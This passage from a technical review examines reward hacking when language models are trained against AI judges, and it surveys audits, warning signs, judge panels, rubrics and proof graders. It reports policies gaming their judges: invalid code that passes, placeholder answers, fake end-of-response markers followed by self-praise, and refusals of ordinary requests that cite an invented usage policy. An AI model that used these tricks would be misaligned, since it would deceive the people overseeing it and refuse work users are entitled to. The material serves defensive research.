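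What a model has already learned also affects how much noise it can tolerate in training. Rahman and colleagues gave models wrong labels for different shares of the training problems. Llama did noticeably worse on mathematics once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in its pretraining text. Llama's training reward was almost the same at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorising the labels. When the researchers first trained a small Llama model on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning, it learned from noisy and self-generated rewards that had failed before. The worked examples were essential, since training on final solutions alone didn't help.

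### Whether lasting improvement needs an outside signal

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue that a model training on its own output cannot tell good data from bad by itself. The signal that decides which outputs to keep must therefore come from outside the model, depend on the consequences of its actions and be hard to manipulate. They don't think a second model is enough, because a model that writes and a model that checks tend to start cooperating tacitly. In their own system, an agent keeps only the code that frees storage space on a simulated network. Most of its improvement came in the first few rounds, so the experiment is only modest evidence that such a signal sustains progress.

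Most of the cases above are compatible with the argument. Lee and colleagues' judge helped in a single training run, and gains from random rewards depended on what the model had already learned. Majority voting improved models quickly but later made them worse on large datasets. The automated researchers had a scorer with access to the true answers.

A result from He and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the argument. They trained Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The reward was the model's own judgment of whether its expression was correct. Around step 200, these judgments became less accurate as training pushed the policy toward exploiting them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. For the instruction-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, it rose from just over 60% to more than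 80%.

No outside check chose which answers to reward, so a strict version of Dodgson and colleagues' requirement is too strong, at least for a run of this length. To judge an expression, the model had to reliably do a short calculation whose result doesn't depend on which answer it prefers. The model's base version improved with one wording of the judging instructions and failed with another.

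## How can you tell that training has left the judge's reliable range?

You can't tell from the training reward alone, because it rises whether the policy is improving or learning to fool the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their 7B policy in four main runs, two with a weak judge and two with a strong one. In every run, the training judge's scores peaked at or just before the last checkpoint. With the strong judge, scores from a panel of three stronger models rose along with the judge's. With the weak judge, the panel's scores peaked around the middle of training, which a developer watching only the reward would have missed.

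### The hidden-anchor audit

A developer can test the policy and the judge on questions with known answers that training never uses. Zhou's hidden anchor works this way, and it can be turned into a general procedure:

1. Choose questions with known answers that resemble the training questions in kind and difficulty, and exclude them from training.
2. Keep the answers out of every prompt that the policy or judge receives, and never base a reward on them.
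3. Before training, have the policy answer the questions and the judge accept or reject each answer. Use the known answers to calculate the policy's accuracy and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates.
4. Repeat this with the same questions at every checkpoint. If the judge changes during training, also run a frozen copy of the original, to separate changes in the answers from changes in the judge.
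5. Stop when the results meet a condition chosen in advance.

One reasonable rule is to conclude that training has left the judge's reliable range when the false-positive rate has been at least 15 percentage points above its starting value at two checkpoints in a row, with no gain in accuracy. The developer then goes back to the last checkpoint before the rise. The rule includes accuracy because the false-positive rate can also rise in a healthy run, since the errors that remain once the policy stops making obvious mistakes are harder to catch. Requiring two checkpoints reduces false alarms. Lyu and colleagues dated the start of exploitation with a similar rule, which required a 5-point rise in exploiting answers at two tests in a row.

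How small a change the audit can detect depends mainly on the number of wrong answers. If the judge accepts a fraction f of n wrong answers, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

Suppose the audit has 128 questions and the policy answers 20% correctly. That leaves about 102 wrong answers, so a false-positive rate of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.09. The difference between two such measurements has a margin of about 0.13, so the rule above requires a rise of 0.15. A rise from 0.65 to 0.89, as in Zhou's experiment, is easy to detect. Zhou's 128 questions were slightly easier, leaving about 89 wrong answers and a margin of 0.10.

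The same 128 questions are much less informative about other quantities. The margin on accuracy is about 7 points, so the audit could easily miss a gain of three points, roughly what Zhou's policy achieved with a perfect reward. If a policy is right 90% of the time, only about 13 of its answers are wrong, and the margin on a false-positive rate of 0.65 grows to 0.26. The developer would then need about 1,020 questions to get 102 wrong answers. The audit also needs enough wrong answers to hard questions, because Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard questions, and an average over all questions could hide it.

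Using the same questions each time makes changes in accuracy easier to detect, because the developer can ignore every question whose result stayed the same. If 21 answers went from wrong to right and 9 went from right to wrong, 30 fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this favourable about 2% of the time.

### When the audit becomes part of the search

An audit becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose between checkpoints. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a developer who tries 99 changes that make no difference and keeps any that beats the best score so far. They calculate that, if the errors in the scores are independent, the developer accepts about four changes on average and ends with a score about 2.5 standard errors too high. For the 128-question audit, that is a false gain of about 9 points. The gain would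 be smaller in practice, because errors are correlated when every version answers the same questions. Of the 90 studies of self-improving systems they examined, only 60% reported results on tasks that were not used for selection.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reuse one test set safely. The method, REUSE, applies the coin-toss test above but requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The system proposing changes receives only the decision to accept or reject each one, never the score. In the paper's experiment, a language model proposed changes to a classification program over 200 rounds. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE cut this to zero, and the final programs were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

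This protection requires a large test set. Suppose a developer allows a 5% chance of any false acceptance, has accepted nothing in nine rounds, and now tests one new model that differs from the old one on 20% of questions. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the developer could reliably detect only an improvement of at least about 17 points with 128 questions, or about 5 points with 1,319. A developer with fewer questions can set aside a second set and use it only once, at the end of training.

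### Estimating the risk before training

Zhou proposes a warning score that needs only the first audit:

starting false-positive rate × (1 − starting accuracy)

This measure is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge. It is correctly low in the settings where Zhou found little inflation. When the 4B model reasoned step by step, it was right 84% of the time, so the measure couldn't exceed 0.16. Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers strictly, which kept the measure below 0.13.

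The score was less useful for ranking the risky settings. The table orders Zhou's Qwen3 models, with reasoning suppressed, by warning scores calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Starting false-positive rate | Warning score | Judge–truth gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 67.3% | 0.55 | 63.5 points |
| 4B | 30.5% | 65.2% | 0.45 | 60.9 points |
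| 14B | 42.2% | 60.8% | 0.35 | 53.1 points |
| 8B | 32.0% | 44.1% | 0.30 | 62.0 points |

The 8B model had the lowest score but the second-largest gap. The score counts only errors that the judge already accepts, and training produced many more that it would accept. 1 minus accuracy is a safer worst-case estimate, and it was 0.68 for the 8B model.

No score calculated at the start can explain why some repeats of a run fail and others don't. Zhou's five Gemma runs began from the same model, and the judge's pass rate became inflated in three of them. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found the same problem in coding, where the initial rate of reward hacking didn't determine when it would take over. They used a few smaller training runs to predict a range of times when hacking was likely to start. By comparing these predictions for different orderings of the training tasks, they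 found some that allowed training to continue 96.6% longer without hacking.

Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure multiplies how often the policy makes a known error by how often the judge accepts it. It also helps predict when exploitation will start, since doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps beforehand. In the main runs, no error pattern took over if it was expected to earn fewer than 1.92 rewards per step of 256 answers. This threshold came from runs with four judges and correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three other judges.

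The judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard questions, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, so a developer still needs to repeat the audit during training. In three of six runs with two planted flaws, the policy first exploited the flaw that the judge accepted less often but had switched to the other by the end.

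### Model Collapse Step

He et al. use a short trial run to compare starting models. They train each model on its own majority votes and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, the model gives nearly unanimous wrong answers to almost every question.

They tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, which collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Models that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. The order in which the models collapsed also stayed fairly stable when the team changed the number of rollouts or the size of each update.

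The seven trials took 662 steps in total, or an estimated 1.19 billion tokens. Training all seven models fully would have taken 6.66 billion, about 5.6 times as many. Both estimates are based on a length of about 7,000 tokens for every answer, so the real saving depends on how long the answers are.

He and colleagues say the method needs no true answers, but their definition of reward accuracy compares each reward with one based on the true answer. A developer without an answer key would need another way to detect the collapse. The measure also comes too late to serve as a warning, because a model at the 1% threshold is already ruined. It helps a developer choose a starting model, but it doesn't show how long a particular judge will remain reliable. The self-reward fidelity that Zhu and colleagues measured addresses that question more directly, but it requires a trusted outside evaluator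 and has no single safe level.

### Cheaper signs and what they miss

Developers can monitor some features of a run without knowing any correct answers. Each reveals some failures and misses others.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Answers that shrink under a reward for whole-answer probability, or the longer outputs in Zhou's affected Gemma runs | Wrong answers of normal length |
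| Repetition | Padding under entropy rewards | Concise wrong answers |
| Entropy | A model becoming more certain | Whether its answers are right |
| Disagreement with a second judge | Errors that only the training judge accepts | Errors that both judges accept |

Entropy is especially easy to misread. In He and colleagues' runs, it fell faster under majority voting than under training on true answers, but it fell during the early gains as well as the later collapse. The original Qwen and Llama models started with higher entropy than versions trained on worked examples, yet collapsed sooner.

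A second judge is more informative because it evaluates the answers themselves. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol for this. 

Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, and a developer watches for a growing gap between their scores. A constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

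Whether the scores move apart depends on which second judge the developer chooses. In one of Zhou's runs, the training judge went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 91%. A Llama judge went only from 48% to 57%, so the difference between the two judges doubled. But a Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%, so a developer using it as the second judge would have seen the difference almost disappear.

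Chen and colleagues express this problem as a formula:

overstatement of the gain = λ × (increase in the training judge's bias)

Here λ is how much of the first judge's bias the second judge shares. If exploiting that bias raises the first judge's scores by 20 points, and the second judge shares half of it, the audit overstates the improvement by 10 points. Estimating λ requires a reference without that bias, such as an answer key or a panel of experts.

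Disagreement between judges can also be a false alarm. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes software agents trained partly on their own comparisons of successful attempts. Every 10 steps, the researchers compared 200 of the agents' verdicts with those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement slipped late in training, but the agents kept improving. Tests had already confirmed that both attempts in each comparison worked, so a mistaken verdict could do less harm than usual.

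Mahmoud and colleagues developed a sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and software then calculates how likely the policy would be to write them without it:

gap = average of [log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric)] per token

The gap is normally negative and rises toward zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judges, it stopped rising or began to fall partway through training. However, it doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, it kept rising toward zero until the end, even though judges shown no rubric preferred the original model's answers.

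A policy that rarely exploits the reward may also be close to failing. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes checkpoints that exploited the reward less than 5% of the time but scored high on probes of how far the policy had internalised the flawed reward. Twenty steps later, their exploitation rate was 37%. Checkpoints that already exploited the reward 15–30% of the time, but scored low on the probes, reached only 25%.

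### Broken code that barely changed the score

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, November 2026) reports a case in which a very easy check would have caught a problem that a judge's score did not show. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two trained versions of it on 421 coding problems. One version had been trained on rewards from running tests and the other on a judge's verdicts.

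In the first evaluation, about 0.4% of each model's answers were invalid Python. In the second, the rate was unchanged for the original model but rose to 63.0% for the version trained on tests and 66.9% for the version trained on verdicts. Almost all the invalid programs had an extra or mismatched closing bracket. Yet pass@32, as scored by the judge, fell only from 96.7% to 94.0% for the version trained on verdicts. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted 60.6% of the invalid programs even though it could see a reference solution.

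Pass@32 hid much of the damage because it requires the judge to accept only one of 32 answers. In the second evaluation, the judge scored the original model 16 points above the version trained on verdicts when each had one attempt per problem, but less than one point above it with 128. When Fetanat ran the programs, the difference was still 16 points with 128 attempts. Developers should report the share of individual answers that the judge accepts, even if they also report pass@k.

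A syntax check takes almost no computation and doesn't run the code. It distinguished the damaged model's answers from the original's better than answer length did, though code that passes can still be wrong. The cause of the damage is unknown. Training on the judge's verdicts probably didn't cause it, since the version trained on tests had the same problem and both versions had produced valid code in the first evaluation. The records don't show whether the model files or settings had changed.

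### Anchors where there is no answer key

For essays, advice or research reports, a developer can ask experts to grade a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a small check of this kind, in which one researcher labelled 48 pairs of claims and sources. The judge agreed with the researcher 80% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge accepted a source that was on a similar topic but did not support the claim. With so few labels, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the check could reveal a very poor judge but not a gradual decline.

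More labels don't help much if experts disagree with each other. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares three experts' ratings of arguments using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The experts' correlations with each other ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, and a 31-billion-parameter judge's correlations with them ranged from 0.45 to 0.47. Ignoring ties, two experts ranked only about 71–77% of pairs of arguments the same way. The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement this low leaves a policy a lot of room to exploit the judge's mistakes. The same convincing errors can also fool both the experts and the judge. Developers can't audit a judge with the labels they used to tune it, because its agreement with those labels can be much higher than its agreement with labels on new examples, as it was in *LLM-as-a-Judge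 Is Not an Oracle*.

Delayed outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a software change stays in use, depend less on anyone's opinion. But by the time an outcome is known, the policy has changed, so the outcome reflects an older checkpoint. Developers can have the current judge score old answers whose outcomes they know, although those answers may not contain the errors that the policy has since learned. Outcomes also don't always reflect the quality of the answer. A team may remove a good software change because its plans changed, and a customer who got bad advice may never come back to complain.

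A developer can get results immediately by planting a known mistake in a good answer and checking whether the judge still accepts it. Fetanat added one extra bracket to nearly all of the original model's programs, and the judge accepted 60.2% of the altered programs, compared with 84.1% before the change. The 60.2% rate was close to the judge's acceptance rate for the damaged models' invalid programs, so the planted error was a good substitute for the real one.

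Developers can also plant tasks or loopholes that expose cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a test suite that accidentally included a case no honest agent could pass. Some agents passed it, which revealed that they had been reading stored answers. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to build loopholes into tasks so that software can detect with certainty when a model uses one.

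However, planted tests cover only the failures that someone thought of, while training rewards any error that gets past the judge. Developers can partly address this by copying mistakes from real runs. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited rubric items. Some involved incomplete answers, and in 21% the answer matched the topic but not the specific claim. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training or between weak and strong judges. A developer could therefore delete one of two required facts from a good answer and check whether the judge still gives full credit. This measures how often the judge misses the omission, but the developer still has to read a sample of the policy's answers to learn how often the policy makes it.

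## How can the judge be made reliable on harder answers?

Freezing the judge, or separating its weights from the policy's, keeps its standards from drifting but doesn't help it catch errors it already couldn't detect. To catch those, a developer needs a better judge or a better way of using the current one.

### Larger judges and panels

A larger judge helps, but not by much. Zhou had larger judges regrade the answers of the 4B policy, which had trained only against its own 4B judge. The 4B judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers from before training and 91% from after, compared with 57% and 77% for a 14B judge. So the 14B judge accepted a larger share of the trained policy's wrong answers than the 4B judge had accepted before training.

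Crude tricks fool some large judges too. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rate was 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1, a reasoning model. A strict judge can also reject many correct answers. In another test they cite, a 7B reward model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

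Zhou also formed a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. After training, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the policy's wrong answers across three runs, and 55% in the most favourable run. In that run, the Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two made almost no difference.

The panel helped so little because its members respond to the same signs of a good answer. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. All three accept 0.9³, or 73%, of the convincing answers and almost none of the clumsy ones, which makes about 36% of wrong answers overall. Each judge alone accepts 50%, so if their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel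 accepts 73% of them.

Zhou proved a general version of this. If every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, the same is true of any panel where an extra vote for an answer can't cause its rejection. Majority and unanimity rules both meet this condition.

Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a 14B judge that wasn't used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. To get all three judges to accept a wrong answer, the policy had to produce errors that are convincing in general, and those also convinced the fourth judge.

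Panels are more useful when only one judge makes a given mistake, such as overrating certain keywords, and when the policy hasn't been trained against the panel. A three-judge panel accepted 16% of the wrong programs from an untrained policy, while its strictest member accepted 26%. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, the panel would have accepted about 7%.

### Answering before judging

Zhou found that the order of a judge's steps matters more than its size. When told to solve each problem itself and reject answers when unsure, the 4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before any comparison and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. The same rule lowered the rate to 3.5% with a Llama judge.

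The rule limits how often the judge can be wrong in this way. Let s be the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. If the judge solves such a question correctly, its answer differs from the policy's, so it rejects the policy's answer. It can accept only when its own answer is wrong too, which happens on a share 1 − s of these questions. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

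The actual rate is usually lower, because the judge has to make the same mistake as the policy. The 4B judge solved these problems with 93% accuracy, so the rate should be at most 7%. When the judge was only told to solve the problem first, its rate was ten times that limit. Its verdicts must have depended on the answer it was shown, which Zhou calls anchoring.

The bound requires the judge's answer not to depend on the policy's. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge has answered guarantees this, and in Zhou's tests it worked about as well as leaving the answer visible. The accuracy s must also be measured on questions the policy got wrong. These tend to be hard, so using the judge's average accuracy over all questions can make the ceiling look lower than it is.

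The rule has a cost as well. A judge that gets a question wrong will reject a correct answer to it. If its accuracy is s on every kind of question, it accepts a share s of correct answers and at most 1 − s of wrong ones. The difference between those two rates, which determines how much a policy can learn from a judge with random errors, is then at least

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

This is above zero only if the judge solves more than half the questions. A judge with 93% accuracy is safe by this measure, but one with 30% accuracy accepts 30% of correct answers and could accept up to 70% of wrong ones.

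In Zhou's code experiment, a judge picks its favourite of 16 programs. Having the judge write its own solution first cut the judge–truth gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8B model but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B model. The 1.7B model solves only about 30% of these problems, so when it answers first, the ceiling on the share of wrong programs it accepts is about 70%, compared with the 45% it accepted when it simply scored them. The judge learns little from comparing a wrong program with its own wrong solution. The ceiling is only a guide here, because two correct programs can look quite different and the judge has to decide whether they match.

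Answering first therefore helps a judge only on problems it can already solve. The main experiment was unusually favourable because the policy's reasoning was switched off. The policy was right 20% of the time on problems that the same model, as judge, could solve 93% of the time. In ordinary training the policy reasons too, so a judge of the same size has much less of an advantage.

The method also prevented cheating when used as a training reward. Over three runs of two rounds each, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But accuracy stayed flat, so the policy learned little. In effect, the judge's answer becomes a pseudo-label. When the judge and policy are the same model, this resembles a majority-vote reward with a single vote, and a longer run could likewise reinforce the model's most common mistakes. The method suits questions that have a short final answer and that the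 judge can usually solve.

### Judges that reason at length

Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no correct final answer to compare against, but a judge can still reason before giving its verdict. This makes it more accurate on fixed sets of answers. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B choose between pairs of answers. It agreed with the dataset's preferences 52% of the time when it answered directly, and 68% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write a critique before its score, which improved accuracy by 3.7–7.3%.

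Training pushes a policy toward answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses, which scoring a fixed set of answers doesn't do. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning judges this way, using small judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores for about 164,000 answers. Some gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

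The table shows how well several judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows whether policies trained against each judge later earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge | Agreement | High scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, direct score, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
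| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Yes |

A judge's agreement on fixed answers didn't predict how gpt-oss-120b would rate the policies trained with it. The third and fourth judges had almost equal agreement, but only the fourth produced highly rated policies. Longer reasoning by the judge also helped. An 8B judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens per answer led to worse reward hacking than one that used about 200, and judges that used nearly 1,000 produced the best scores on average.

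However, one of these apparent successes was the policy that refused ordinary requests and cited an invented usage policy. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies had found a strategy that worked. The refusals included a false end-of-response marker followed by self-praise, so the praise looked like someone else's assessment. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judging instructions to target this tactic, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

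The evaluator gpt-oss-120b was not fully independent, because the small judges had learned from its scores and reasoning. A policy that learned to fool those judges might therefore be expected to fool gpt-oss-120b too, but this can't explain why the tactic also worked on GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, the judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The policy learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 86.2% on difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

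Reasoning is most useful when the judge can work through the steps that decide the verdict, as it can with a calculation. It helps less when the answer can change what the judge thinks the task is. It also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy, and comparing answers in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them one at a time.

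### Judges that run code

Some verdicts depend on facts that a language model can't reliably establish just by reading. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a letter written all in capitals, with at least 40 Os. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge counted 23 Os in one reply and 20 in the other, and chose the wrong one. A judge that could run Python counted 58 and 60, found that the second reply wasn't all in capitals, and chose the first.

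Access to Python helped the judge only after training. On tests of whether a reply follows exact instructions, Qwen3-8B judges that scored replies one at a time were right 57% of the time without Python and 34% with it. Xu and colleagues then trained the judge on about 26,000 sets of answers with known preferences. The judge earned full reward only if its verdict was right, its format was valid and its code ran without errors in at most three calls. After training, it was right 78% of the time.

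The gains depended on whether code could settle the question. When the judge compared pairs of answers, training with tools raised its accuracy on mathematics from 80% to 94%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 57% to 59%, and fell slightly when the judge scored answers one at a time. A program can count letters or repeat a calculation, but it can't supply a chemistry fact that the judge doesn't know. A judge trained on the same data without tools did slightly better on chat and safety.

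Xu and colleagues tested the judge on fixed answers and used it to pick the best of several, but they didn't use it as a training reward. In training, a policy could learn to make errors that the judge's code doesn't catch. For instance, if the judge tests a program on three inputs, a program that works only on inputs like those would pass.

### Reference answers and rubrics

Weak judges can fail even when they are given the correct answer and only have to compare the policy's answer with it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gave a 1.5B judge the true answer to each GSM8K problem and used the judge's score from 1 to 5 as the reward. The score rose sharply, while the policy's test accuracy peaked early. Penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point prevented the worst of this. Penalising the size of the gradient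 worked better and let a weaker judge match the results of a stronger one.

Giving the judge a reference can create a new weakness. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training a model to propose research ideas, with a judge that saw the abstract of the real paper. The model learned to write placeholders such as "your answer here". The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers with full marks.

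Giving the judge reference answers for a few questions may be enough to stabilise training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy eventually learned to get its judge to approve wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed. Adding the true answer to the judge's prompt for just 1% of questions prevented the collapse. This is surprising because the policy could still have earned rewards by fooling the judge on the other 99%, and the result needs repeating in other settings.

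For open-ended questions, a reference can be turned into a rubric. A rubric for the shop question might give credit for multiplying by 0.8 and then by 1.2, for concluding that the price is 4% lower, and for not claiming that the changes cancel. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 such criteria for each question, and GPT-4o-mini used them to grade a 7B policy's answers. The table shows the policy's score on 1,000 questions from HealthBench after training with different rewards.

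| Basis of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues tested how well judges could tell good medical answers from altered ones, and found that rubrics helped small judges the most. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "is concise". Training with rubrics also improved results on HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards and graded the trained policies, so some of the gain may have come from learning what that judge accepts. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice science questions, where the method also improved results.

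Experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues support that suspicion. GPT-4o-mini increasingly gave their policy credit that three stronger models rejected. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A stronger judge therefore removed most of the errors in applying the rubric.

It couldn't correct the rubric itself. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being accurate or leaving something out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual accuracy fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

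Rubrics work best when quality mostly means covering points that someone can list in advance. They are bad at penalising false or irrelevant additions, because nobody can list them all. Developers can sometimes add a rule once they have seen a trick that fools the judge. When a judge in *OPD Before RL* regraded answers after being told not to reward mere claims of correctness, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A similar attempt by Liu and colleagues failed, so a new rule needs testing on the answers that prompted it.

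### Trained proof graders

A judge can't grade a mathematical proof by matching a short answer, and a valid proof may look nothing like the reference. General-purpose models are often too lenient with proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had graded. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs, but also 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones.

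Models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting bad ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This fits the independence bound, which implies that a judge's ability limits the errors it can catch. But GPT-5.5, which seldom left gaps in its own arguments, often missed them in other proofs. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all for trivial omissions.

DeepSeek trained a specialised grader. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe, experts first scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score, with the reward

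1 − |predicted score − expert score|

The grader could still earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults, so the team trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and multiplied the reward by that model's score. The second model's average score for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The grader's score then became the main part of the reward for a model that writes proofs. When this model assessed its own work, it tended to claim that flawed proofs were correct, so the team also rewarded accurate self-assessment, giving it a weight of 0.24 and the proof a weight of 0.76. A worthless proof with an accurate assessment therefore earns 0.24, while the same proof with a claim of full marks earns nothing. Expert markers found that the final model, using many rounds of checking and revision, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International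 Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. This is the best evidence that a trained judge can support progress on hard problems that have no answer key.

Checking a proof many times is central to the method, since one reading can easily miss a subtle flaw. Kong and colleagues tested this with their own grader, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,000 expert reports and 1,200 repaired proofs. It rejected 77% of invalid proofs in a single reading and 85% when a proof had to pass all eight readings, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. If the readings had missed flaws independently, eight of them would have let through fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 instead of 15%, so repeated readings by one model share errors much as the members of a panel do. The test had only 94 proofs, and the grader may have seen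 other proofs of the same problems in training.

Automatic marks can remain generous on the hardest problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that averaging automatic marks gave DeepSeek's model 73.8% on a set of advanced olympiad problems, where human experts had given it 61.9%. A stricter rule for combining the marks gave 57.7%. Checking every step separately may help with research-level work. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a system that does this caught the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of eleven valid ones. It held back the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. With only ten invalid proofs in the test, the system's true miss rate could be as high as about 26%.

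Rewarding individual steps also gives the policy something new to exploit. The grader in *ScalePRM* (2025) learned to check steps without true answers, and training with its rewards beat training on true answers in competition mathematics. But with some versions of the reward, policies split simple operations into many trivial steps to raise the share marked correct. With another, they put the whole solution into one step, so that a single approval earned full marks. Some policies added a different problem to the end of the answer, and the grader graded that problem instead.

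As the proof writer improves, the grader needs new examples of flawed proofs, and experts can't mark them all. In its last two rounds, DeepSeek labeled proofs automatically. The grader read each proof many times, and other runs checked any faults it reported. If enough reports of a fault held up, the proof received the lowest score that any reading had given it. If no reported fault held up, it received full marks. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if the grader misses the same flaw in every reading, the proof enters its next training set labeled as correct, so experts still need to mark a sample of the proofs that pass every check.

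## How can training be kept to what the model can judge?

A developer can use a judge's verdicts on some questions and not others. For example, the same judge may be reliable on short word problems but far too lenient on competition problems. The developer can then use its verdicts to reward the policy on the word problems and handle the competition problems another way.

### Sorting questions by how well the judge does

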